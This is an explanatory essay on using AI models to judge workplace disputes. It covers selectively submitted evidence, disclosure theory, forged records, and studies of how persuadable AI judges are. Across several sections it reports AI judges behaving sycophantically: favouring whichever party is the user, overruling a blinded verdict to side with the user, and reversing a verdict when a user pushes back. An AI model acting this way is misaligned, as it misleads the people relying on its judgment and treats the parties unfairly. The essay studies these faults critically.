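A short calculation shows how much the selection of messages matters. Suppose the worker sent ten messages in the thread, and the judge initially considers harassment as likely as not. Each message had a 50 per cent chance of being hostile if the worker was harassing the colleague, and a 20 per cent chance if the two were merely having a bad week. The judge reads three messages, all hostile.

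Because the judge started at even odds, the answer depends only on how much more likely this file is if harassment occurred than if it didn't.

| How the employer chose the messages | Chance of this file if there was harassment | Chance if there wasn't | Probability of harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 12.5% | 0.8% | 94% |
| Three hostile ones, from a thread with at least three | 94.5% | 32.2% | 75% |
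| Every hostile message in the thread | 11.7% | 20.1% | 37% |

Three hostile messages out of three in a random sample are strong evidence of harassment, because that would happen one time in eight in a harassing thread (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and less than one time in a hundred in an ordinary one.

An employer that searches for hostile messages will find three in almost any harassing thread, but also in about a third of ordinary ones, so finding them proves much less about whether harassment occurred.

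Suppose the employer submits three hostile messages from a thread of ten. If it would have submitted every hostile message it had, the judge can infer that the other seven were not hostile. A harassing thread of ten would contain five hostile messages on average, and an ordinary one would contain two. Three is closer to two, so the file is mild evidence against harassment.

The judge reads the same three messages in each case, so careful reading cannot reveal which probability is right. The judge also needs information about how the employer chose the messages and how long the thread was. In a thread of 40 messages, nearly every worker would have sent at least three hostile ones at these rates, so three hostile messages picked by the employer would leave the probability at almost exactly 50 per cent.

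The rates are invented, and real messages are not independent, since one insult tends to provoke another. Counting messages also ignores their content, and a single threat may matter more than nine rude remarks. But as long as hostile messages are more common in harassment, three hostile messages that someone picked out are weaker evidence of harassment than three found in a random sample. They are weaker still if they are known to be the only hostile ones.

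An AI judge that knew nothing about how the record was selected could reasonably say it needed more information, but some evidence suggests that AI models are reluctant to do so. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines AI judges that check a claim against evidence and can rule that the evidence supports it, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. The judges gave the last two verdicts too rarely, although their instructions listed when to find a conflict and all three worked examples ended in that verdict. Checking facts differs from judging a quarrel, but both require a judge that can say when the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

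*What Did They Mean?* (2026) found that language models also overwhelmingly settled on one coherent story when they read ambiguous messages between people, and that different models could be equally confident about incompatible stories. If a worker wrote "enjoy your promotion, you earned it", earlier messages might show whether this was sarcasm, but an AI that has not seen them may pick a reading anyway.

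### When an employer would show everything

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) examines when an interested party will reveal evidence that it could hide. In its "persuasion game", a salesman can conceal facts about a product but cannot lie about them. If revealing facts costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume that anything withheld is very bad, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

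The same reasoning applies to the employer if the judge knows that the thread has ten messages and assumes that any the employer leaves out were harmless. The judge puts the probability of harassment at 37 per cent if the employer shows three hostile messages, 70 per cent if it shows four, and 90 per cent if it shows five. An employer that has five would therefore greatly weaken its case by showing only three, so it shows all five. Soon employers show three only when they have no more, which makes the judge's assumption correct.

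This result is encouraging because the judge only needs to be sceptical and to know how much evidence there is. It doesn't need to see the other messages or trust the employer. But *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) lists several ways the result can fail. For example, disclosure may be costly, or the judge may not know what evidence the other side holds. The second problem is likely to be common in workplaces.

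For example, suppose a thread has ten messages, and there is an even chance that a broken phone destroyed all but three random ones before the employer could copy them. Otherwise the employer has all ten and would show every hostile one. A judge who sees three hostile messages and doesn't know which happened should put the probability of harassment at about 54 per cent. If the employer actually has the whole thread, and exactly three messages in it are hostile, this uncertainty helps the employer, because the estimate is 17 percentage points higher than it would be if the judge knew that no messages were lost.

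Rappoport proves that a party does better if the judge believes it has less evidence, whatever evidence it really has. He connects this to the "CSI effect", the finding that jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence, presumably because they expect the prosecutor to have more. An employer therefore has a reason to say that its chat system deletes messages after 30 days, so an AI arbiter should check whether that is true.

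A party that must report everything it finds can still gain an advantage by choosing how to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* describes a hypothetical prosecutor who must disclose the full result of an investigation but can decide how to conduct it. Thirty of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor picks a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The test therefore incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, and the judge convicts all 60 despite knowing these figures.

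An HR department could give an AI judge a one-sided record by searching a worker's messages for 20 swear words, even if it handed over every result. The search would find the worker's outburst but probably miss the colleague's politely worded taunts.

Another safeguard is an opposing party who can present evidence. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), found that competition between the parties is not generally enough to bring out the truth. But if their interests are sufficiently opposed, even a fairly naive judge can reach the right decision, because each side reveals what the other would hide. This is the usual argument for hearing both parties, but it fails when a worker has lost access to the chat system.

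### People who know they have heard one side

Human judges are not naturally good at allowing for missing evidence either. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 American students short accounts of six legal cases. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for talking to staff on the shop floor, and he sued for false arrest. Some students also read arguments from both sides, some from only one side, and some from neither. All of them guessed how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, had voted for the plaintiff.

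The students who read only one side's arguments knew they were missing the other's, because the instructions told them so repeatedly. They could also have worked out much of what the other side would say, since the arguments contained no facts beyond the neutral summary that everyone received. Even so, those who read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed an average of 12.3 votes, and those who read only the defendant's guessed 9.5.

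Students who had read only one side were also slightly more confident than those who had read both, although their guesses were generally less accurate. A single story is more coherent than two conflicting ones, and people seem to mistake coherence for accuracy. When actors delivered the arguments on video to another 203 students, the gap between the two groups' guesses grew to almost five votes.

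In a final experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked some students whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than those they had read. Answering this question cut the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so the problem seems to have been mainly that they hadn't thought about the other side's arguments.

An employer could easily build that question into an AI arbiter by requiring it to write down, before deciding, what the absent party might say and which documents would support it. This might help the AI less than it helped the students, who already had all the facts and lacked only the arguments. Even if the AI guessed that a colleague may have provoked the worker, it could not guess that the colleague wrote "s-s-sorry, take your time" at 9.14 that morning.

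### Which side is "me"?

Sycophancy is easier to study than missing evidence, because a researcher can change who is asking and keep everything else the same. Christian and Mazor (2026) did this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 disputes about matters such as overhanging trees, dirty dishes, loans, inheritances and conflicts at work, and told each one twice from the same set of facts, once from each party's point of view.

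The model always read both accounts in full. The researchers changed only which account came first and which was labelled "my side" or "their side", then asked the model to choose between "You" and "Them". A model that judged the dispute on its content would favour the same party whatever the labels.

Both models the researchers tested favoured the user. The researchers measured each model's lean towards an answer in logits, a scale based on the logarithm of the odds. Moving the "my side" label to a party shifted GPT-4.1 towards that party by an average of 9.34 logits, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B by 16.10. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise have been evenly split, its shift would raise a party's chance of winning from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

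GPT-4.1's results varied a good deal around the average, and in a minority of disputes it leaned against the user. Christian and Mazor point out that these cases do not offset the others, because a worker who loses unfairly is not helped when a stranger wins unfairly.

The researchers told the models not to be sycophantic or favour the user just for being the one asking, but this did not solve the problem. Qwen remained heavily biased towards the user, while GPT-4.1 overcorrected and became biased against the user by 5.94 logits. Asking GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to imagine not knowing, reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

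An employer may not be able to make an AI neutral by writing "be neutral" in its instructions. The instruction might do nothing, or it might make the AI harsher on whichever party submits the case. An HR manager who read a few stern answers could easily mistake them for impartiality.

In an HR department, the person using the employer's AI assistant is usually the manager. A worker might also ask it about a grievance, but the manager asks it to assess the evidence and draft the outcome. Sycophancy would then favour the employer, even if nobody designed the assistant to do so.

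### Clearing both sides of the same quarrel

Models newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 have related faults. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models with 1,000 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The first story in each pair was a post whose author the forum had cleared, and the second described the same conflict from the other person's side. The models had to rule on whether each narrator was at fault, without explaining their rulings.

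If a model clears both parties to a dispute when each tells their own side, its judgment of at least one of them was probably too lenient. Klem and Peters counted how often models cleared both parties, in consumer chat apps and through the programming interface (API) that software developers use.

| Model | Cleared both sides, through the API | Cleared both sides, in the chat app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
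| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Companies that sell AI arbiters would normally build them through the API, while a manager who pastes a complaint into a chat app gets the app's behaviour. A good test result for one does not apply to the other, even if the models have the same name. Three of the four models were more lenient in the app, possibly because companies instruct their apps to be warm, but the study could not establish the cause.

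These rates do not measure sycophancy alone. Each narrator tells a slanted story, so even a model that isn't sycophantic might clear both because it accepts each account as true. A model that judged nobody to be at fault would also count as clearing both, since it had only two labels to choose from. Christian and Mazor avoided the first problem by always showing both accounts.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, isolated the effect of replying to the person being judged in another way. They showed seven models 200 posts from the same forum, first as a story about an unnamed narrator and then as a message from the user. In one post, someone on jury duty recognised the defendant as an old enemy from college, kept quiet and pushed for a conviction. Asked to evaluate the narrator, a model called this highly unethical. When the same words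 came from the user, it said the experience must have been surprising and intense.

The models often criticised the narrator but not the user for the same conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7 per cent of its critical judgments in this way, and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3 per cent. The reverse was rare. Li and colleagues asked for an evaluation only in the version about a narrator, so some models may have held back because the user hadn't asked for a verdict. An arbiter is always asked for one, so it would probably hold back less.

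Emotion made the problem worse for most of the models. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash how the user had been feeling raised its sycophancy by 17 to 25 percentage points. Across the models, loneliness and distress had the largest effects. Many people are distressed when they report bullying or face dismissal, so an employer risks this bias if it has a chatbot comfort the complainant and then make the finding in the same conversation.

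Stored memories of a user can have a similar effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 American students. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a memory profile of the user, its agreement with users who asked for personal advice rose by 45 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's rose by 33 per cent, but GPT 5.1's did not change significantly. GPT 5.1's result suggests that developers can avoid the problem. Until they all do, an AI that has spent six months helping a manager write emails is a poor choice to judge that manager's complaint.

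People do not always benefit from telling their own side of a story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models changed their verdicts after small changes to stories of everyday conflict, including changes to who narrated them. In one story, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which had made her anxious before. Three of the four models first found nobody at fault. The changes to this story altered 26 verdicts, and 24 of those moved the narrator from innocent to blameworthy. A worker therefore cannot assume that a first-person statement will help, but the verdict may still depend on how they write it.

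Sycophancy can also damage a case before any judge sees it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models cleared users in an average of 51 per cent of conflicts where the Reddit forum had blamed them. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a more critical AI. Those who used the sycophantic one were more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and rated its answers more highly.

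Two colleagues who each consult a chatbot the night before a mediation may both arrive more certain of their case and less willing to apologise. Because people prefer the AI that misleads them, satisfaction surveys would not reveal this effect.

### Hiding who is asking

A human judge cannot forget that one party is a friend, but software can start a fresh copy of an AI judge and leave that fact out. Christian and Mazor gave their two models a tool for consulting such a copy. The models rarely used it for disputes unless the researchers arranged it, and when the models did consult a copy, they often left out information it needed.

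The researchers therefore prepared the blinded version themselves, replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". They had a copy of the model judge this version, then gave its verdict to the model that knew who the user was. GPT-4.1 followed the blinded verdict 79 per cent of the time, which reduced its bias much more than any instruction had.

Some bias remained. GPT-4.1 followed the blinded copy's verdict in 83 per cent of cases when it favoured the user and in 76 per cent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor describe this as knowing sycophancy, since the model had seen an unbiased answer and overruled it more often when it went against the user. An employer could avoid this by making the blinded verdict final, so that a model told who is asking can't change it.

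Removing earlier opinions from the file may also help. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas and found that a view's influence on them depended on who was said to hold it. Views presented as a model's own earlier answers generally had more influence. If an employer used an AI to draft the original finding, telling the same model on appeal that it wrote the draft could make it less likely to reverse the finding.

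Blinding is harder in a real workplace file than in a story about dirty dishes. GPT-4.1 often left in words such as "he" or "her" even in a simpler test, which was to remove a person's gender from a description. A letter that begins "I am writing to inform you of the outcome of your disciplinary hearing" reveals which party is the employer, however the parties are labelled. Blinding also hides some relevant information. A manager who shouts at a trainee has done something worse than a trainee who shouts back, and a judge who doesn't know their jobs cannot take that into account.

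Blinding also doesn't help with evidence the judge never sees. If the software changed the worker's name to "Person D" and the employer's to "Person Q", the AI would still read only three hostile messages. If it treated them as a random sample, it would still put the probability of harassment at 94 per cent, though the procedure would look much fairer. Showing the AI both parties' accounts, as Christian and Mazor did, would help more, because the worker could at least say that other messages existed, and the AI would then have to decide whether to obtain them.

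### Edited transcripts, automatic notes and forged messages

People can falsify workplace records, although disclosure theory usually assumes that they can only hide evidence. Many chat programs let people edit or delete a message after sending it, and anyone can crop a screenshot. If the colleague deletes "s-s-sorry, take your time" and leaves the worker's angry reply, even a complete export of the thread may give a false picture. An arbiter needs the text and, where the system keeps it, the edit history.

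Automatic meeting notes can produce a one-sided record without anyone intending it. If a worker tells an investigator, "Yes, I sent those, after he had mocked me all week", a summary may record only that the worker admitted sending the messages. The note is accurate, but it leaves out the defence. An AI judge that reads only the note will probably treat it as a confession.

Transcription software can also add words that nobody said. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, and found that about 1 per cent of its transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences. Nearly two-fifths of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. They were more common for people with aphasia, a language disorder, who pause for longer when they speak. A worker who stammers might face a similar risk. Transcription has improved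 since then, but even one invented threat in 1,000 hearings could get someone fired. Employers should keep the recording and let both sides correct the notes before an AI relies on them.

Outright forgery is rarer, but it has happened in workplace disputes. Andrea Rossbach sued her former employer, Montefiore Medical Center in New York, for sexual harassment and produced an image of text messages that she said her supervisor had sent. An expert noticed that the phone she said she had used could not display an emoji as it appeared in the image. In 2021 a federal judge dismissed the case after finding that she had fabricated the messages. An AI given only the text of the messages would have had no sign that they were fake.

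Generative AI has made recordings easier to forge too. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of a high school near Baltimore, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school district put him on leave, and he received threats. Police later concluded that the school's athletic director, whose conduct Eiswert had been investigating, had made the recording with AI. An arbiter that had the recording but didn't know where it came from would have been judging Eiswert's behaviour when it should have been judging the athletic director's.

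One technical safeguard is a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of a file. If the chat system records the hash of each message when someone sends it, an arbiter can later confirm that the text is unchanged. But a hash computed after the dispute began shows only that nobody has changed the file since then, not that the file was genuine or complete when it was hashed. To check that, the arbiter would do better to get the messages directly from the company that runs the chat service than from either party.

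### Ask for the whole thread, and count a refusal

The simplest remedy for a cherry-picked excerpt is to require the rest of the record. Under the rule of completeness in American federal courts, when one party introduces part of a document, the other can insist that the court also consider any other part that fairness requires. An AI arbiter could apply a stricter version automatically. Whenever either side submitted a message, it would request everything the two people had sent each other in, say, the month before and the week after, and give both sides a copy.

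An AI can read 4,000 messages in minutes, which weakens the objection employers often make that collecting and reading so much material takes too long. Privacy is a better objection, because a long thread may mention a third colleague's illness or divorce. The system could black out such passages and mark where it had done so, and a neutral person could check that it hadn't removed anything relevant. An arbiter would also need to ask about other channels, since two colleagues who are polite in the office chat may be insulting each other on WhatsApp.

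If a party could produce the rest of the record but won't, the judge can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt that party's case. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), for example, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to value them as the finest that would fit the setting.

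In a more recent case, Laura Zubulake sued her employer, the bank UBS, for sex discrimination, and staff deleted relevant emails although the bank's lawyers had told them to keep such material. In 2004 the judge decided to tell the jury it could infer that the lost emails would have hurt UBS's case. The following year the jury awarded Zubulake about $29 million, though she also had other evidence.

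For the three messages, an adverse inference would mean assuming that the other seven were not hostile, which lowers the probability of harassment from as much as 94 per cent to 37 per cent. The employer then has a strong reason to produce the full thread if it contains more hostile messages. Milgrom's theory requires this scepticism. A developer can write it into an AI arbiter's rules and test whether the AI applies it by submitting the same three messages with different explanations of how the employer chose them. If the AI gives the same answer each time, it is ignoring how the employer chose the messages.

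The inference should depend on why the evidence is missing. Since 2015, American federal courts have allowed this inference for lost electronic records only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. That protects an employer whose server failed, but it leaves the worker to prove what the employer intended. A fairer rule for a small dispute might treat the contents of innocently lost messages as unknown and require the employer to prove its case without them.

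An AI arbiter also should not automatically draw the same inference against both sides when messages are missing. A worker whose employer has closed their account cannot produce the thread, however much it would help. Counting its absence against the worker would punish them for something the employer did. The arbiter needs to find out who could have supplied a missing message before it draws any conclusion from the gap.

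## Do AI verdicts follow the merits or the better argument?

Suppose an AI arbiter has the whole message thread and a statement from each side. Both sides accept that the worker sent three hostile messages to a colleague who had mocked the worker's stammer that morning. They disagree about whether a final written warning was too harsh. An HR adviser who has written 200 of these statements sends two tidy pages for the employer, while the worker types four angry paragraphs on a phone. If the arbiter upholds the warning, it may be because the employer had the better case or only because its statement was better written.

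A judge has to be open to argument because, as Fuller pointed out, a hearing loses its meaning if nothing the parties say could change the result. But if a judge always agrees with the more skilful advocate, the party who can afford that advocate will usually win. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, use "persuadability" for how much a verdict depends on who argued the case. They think a judge needs some of it but not too much, and don't claim to know the right amount.

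### Cases without an answer key

Some disputes have an answer that anyone can check. If a contract required payment within 30 days and the customer paid on day 45, the payment was late. It is harder to say whether a warning was reasonable when an employee responded angrily to mockery, because no rule states how much provocation excuses such a response. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, count open terms such as "reasonableness" among the main difficulties for AI judges. They add that a judge must reach a decision even when the law is unclear. Two careful judges could read the same messages and disagree, and a researcher would have no established correct answer to compare their decisions with.

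One way to test an AI's verdicts is to compare them with those of ordinary people, since courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done. Duke University researchers did this and found that chatbots performed well in some areas but showed worrying trends, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026). Another way is to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, as Suttle and Lillis did with the advocate, and see whether the verdict changes.

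### Fifteen appeals, argued again by AI

One study used 15 real appeals in which the judges disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A split decision suggests that competent experts can defend either answer. An AI summarised the facts of each case and the arguments on both sides.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then acted as advocates. The researchers chose these models because earlier trials suggested that some were more convincing than others. Each model wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments.

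The judges were 20 configurations of AI models, which ranged from the leading models of late 2025 to much smaller ones and had different amounts of time to reason. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. Every judge saw the same roughly 1,200 match-ups, for a total of about 24,000 trials.

The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so no advocate got the stronger side more often than the others except by chance. If a judge looked only at the merits, each advocate would win about half of its trials. Suttle and Lillis measure how far a judge departs from that. If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of those trials, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

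|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the difference is 50, and dividing it by 200 gives a score of 0.25. The score ranges from 0, when the two win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins.

A score of 0.25 would mean that swapping the two advocates reverses the verdict in about half of all cases. If the merits alone settle 50 of 100 trials, the better advocate wins about 25 of those, because it has the stronger side about half the time. To reach the 75 wins that this score represents, it must also win the other 50, whichever side it argues.

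### How often the better advocate won

All 20 judges were persuadable to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won 58 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. By the reasoning above, the choice of advocate decided roughly 16 to 42 cases in every 100. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63 per cent of the time before the least persuadable judge and over 90 per cent before the most persuadable.

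The leading models did better than most. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 as the judge, the stronger advocate won about 60 to 63 per cent of the time on average, and 66 to 79 per cent in the most unequal match. The developers have since replaced all three models, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test on the newer ones.

Routine disputes should depend less on advocacy than these appeals, which the researchers picked because they were hard. But skilled writing could have more influence in a workplace case. The judges in the experiment received a neutral summary of the facts, and the advocates were told to stick to it. In a disciplinary case, each side usually tells its own version of what happened.

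It is also unclear whether 60 per cent is better or worse than the figure for human judges. People pay for good lawyers because they expect to win more often with them, so human judges are surely persuadable to some degree. Suttle and Lillis did not run their test on judges or senior lawyers, and they call for somebody to do so.

### Whose statement comes first

Suttle and Lillis also repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11 per cent of trials for the steadiest judge and 58 per cent for the least steady. Three of the 20 judges leaned consistently towards the party they read about first, and five towards the party they read about second. For the other 12, the changes went both ways.

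Some of this order effect could be random variation, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. To check, the researchers had the judges decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, so two runs on the same case would differ at most about 6 per cent of the time, whereas swapping the order of the arguments changed 18 per cent of its verdicts. However, a judge might vary more from run to run when it is given two arguments, which this check would not detect.

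The order in which newer models read the answers still affects their verdicts. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested AI judges on pairs of answers to general questions, with one answer better than the other. Many of the judges were "decision models", a new, cheap kind that returns a probability without writing out any reasons. On one benchmark, swapping the order changed 7.7 to 12.9 per cent of the verdicts of the strongest decision models and 38.6 per cent of those of a weak one. At a rate of 12 per cent, an arbiter that heard 1,000 cases a year would decide 120 of them differently if it read the two parties' statements in the opposite order.

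The order in which the two sides are heard affects human judges too. Unlike a human, software can judge every case twice, once in each order, with no memory of the first hearing. If the two verdicts differ, the arbiter should treat the case as too close for it to call rather than issue the first verdict.

### When a low score is a bad sign

A judge can score low on persuadability because it forms its own view and sticks to it, or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and picks almost at random. A judge that tossed a coin in every case would score about zero, since each advocate would win half the time.

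To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis first asked each judge to decide from the facts alone. They then gave it the same facts with a single argument for the opposite result. A judge with its own view of the case should usually reach the same decision both times.

| Judge | Average win rate of the stronger advocate | Verdicts that changed when the order changed | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
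|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more reasoning) | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat model) | 69% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 59% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the lowest average persuadability of all 20 judges, but that score alone doesn't show independence. Changing the order of the arguments altered its verdict more often than if it had decided by coin toss, and a single argument nearly always swayed it. Probably either side could persuade it, and it had no good way to choose between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had low scores on all three measures, which is consistent with working out their own answers.

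However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55 per cent of the time when the researchers presented the opposing argument as a user's reply to its earlier answer, compared with 11 per cent otherwise. The argument was no better when presented this way, so sycophancy is a likely cause. An employer that lets a manager argue with the arbiter after a draft verdict would run the same risk.

An employer that compared products only by how rarely the better advocate won could buy one whose verdicts are guesses. Both the employer and any union that wanted to challenge its choice would need to look at all three tests.

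### Substance or style?

Persuasion can improve an AI judge's decision, for example when an advocate points out that the employer's own policy requires an informal talk before any warning. The decision is no better if the judge changes its mind merely because the advocate writes more elegantly.

Suttle and Lillis looked for signs that AI verdicts follow the merits and for signs that they follow the better argument. They gave some AI advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real appeal. In a follow-up test, GPT-4o with the summary beat GPT-4o without it before all four judges, winning 56 to 68 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1 gained less, perhaps because its own arguments already covered most of the points. The advocate with the summary won all eight comparisons across the two models, which would happen by chance about once in 256 tries. The content of an argument therefore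 makes some difference, although only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own.

AI models generally know more American law than Irish law, and in 34 of 40 comparisons, the AI judges distinguished more between advocates in the American cases than in the Irish ones. This also suggests that they were partly assessing the law, since a judge that responded only to style should have reacted much the same in both countries. In individual comparisons, though, the difference was often too small to rule out chance.

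The AI judges also responded to something that human readers either did not notice or did not value. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o's lowest, while the AI judges consistently found them the weakest. The graduates' choices are not a firm standard either, since they agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than the 90 or so expected by chance.

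The AI judges differed in whether they favoured the advocate who made more separate points. That advocate won 43 to 45 per cent of the time when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, but 57 to 59 per cent when the small Qwen3-8B was. An experienced company that knew which model would decide could exploit this by lengthening or shortening its statements, while a worker with only one case would have to guess which approach to take.

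### Accuracy and consistency beside human judges

Human judges are the baseline for assessing AI verdicts, but not a very steady one. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The experiment used an imaginary war crimes appeal and varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite.

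In a later experiment, judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made factual or legal errors, whereas the models applied the rules the same way every time and made no mistakes. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described both experiments. He points out that law students also apply rules rigidly and that few people would want them as judges, and he doesn't conclude that AI should take over.

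Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found similar rigidity in a study of about 50,000 decisions by three AI models, laypeople, lawyers and judges. Humans balanced the legal rule against what seemed just. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and those told to do justice disregarded the law. Asking for reasons hardly changed this.

This could matter more to the worker with the stammer than how well anyone writes. If the policy says that three hostile messages earn a final warning, a rigid AI might uphold the warning and treat the mockery as irrelevant. If the employer's instructions told it to be fair, it might overturn the warning because of the mockery. One sentence written by the employer could affect the outcome more than anything the worker says at the hearing. But a rigid judge won't excuse a charming salesman for messages that got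 a less popular colleague into trouble.

The models in Katz and Zamir's study also varied much less from one decision to the next than the humans did. *Generative Gap Filling*, a 2026 study of legal interpretation, likewise reports more disagreement among people than among models. But in Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, two models' advice on whether to break a contract for a better offer differed by 96 percentage points.

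An earlier study, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), seems to contradict the finding that AI judges are consistent. It turned 500 American appeals in which the judges disagreed into short questions and asked three models each question 20 times, with settings meant to remove randomness. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent.

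The type of case probably explains much of the difference. When a clear rule settles a case, a model can apply it the same way every time, but the arguments in a split appeal are nearly balanced, so a tiny variation can change the result. The measure was also strict, counting a model as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed. These models date from 2024, so their exact rates are a poor guide to how current models perform.

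A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed because the model had weighed the interests differently. A worker who lost such a case would receive respectable reasons but never learn that another run would have produced equally respectable reasons for the other side.

Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, from office after he settled a difficult custody question by tossing a coin. Posner accepts that some cases are nearly a coin toss, but he wants a human to decide them "so we can argue about it". An AI arbiter could at least be open about a close case in a way no human judge can, by deciding it 20 times and telling the parties, for example, that 14 of the answers favoured the employer.

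### How accurate are the verdicts?

The three models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study agreed with the real court 46 to 54 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing would. This is a poor measure of accuracy, because one of the three judges in each case had dissented. The models agreed with each other more often, 70 to 79 per cent of the time. They may have shared a bias, or the short summaries may have worded the questions in favour of one side.

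Tests with an answer key suggest that AI has improved quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They averaged 72 per cent for factual accuracy but below 40 per cent for the accuracy of their legal reasoning. In late 2026, Subramanian found that Claude Opus 5.5, with time to reason, picked the correct answer in 94.7 per cent of pairs on a general benchmark. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the newer result makes it unsafe to assume that AI judges still reason as badly as the models did in the Polish exam.

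The Polish examiners found that the best answers looked like professional judgments until someone read them carefully. A worker without a lawyer may not be able to read a judgment that carefully, and may accept a bad one because it is well written.

Workplace codes of conduct create a further problem because they contain many rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges whether a chatbot's replies broke rules. In one example, the reply encouraged a parent to give a ten-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, but none when it checked the whole rulebook containing that rule. The judges were almost always more lenient with the full rulebook, and every model became less consistent as the rulebook grew.

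The tests used rules for chatbots, but a staff handbook with 80 rules could produce the same inconsistency. An AI judge might find that an employee's messages broke the rule on respectful language when given only that rule, but find no violation when given the whole handbook. The manager who writes the question could therefore change the verdict without making any argument. In the tests, clearer rules and further training of the model made the answers more consistent, but telling the AI judges to reason in structured steps did not reliably help.

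### Complaints that workers write with AI

If AI judges respond to skilled argument, workers can now get some of that skill from a chatbot. Gallagher surveyed 501 British employers, and 33 per cent of those with more bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes named AI-written complaints as a contributing factor (*AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*, Scottish Legal News, 3 December 2026).

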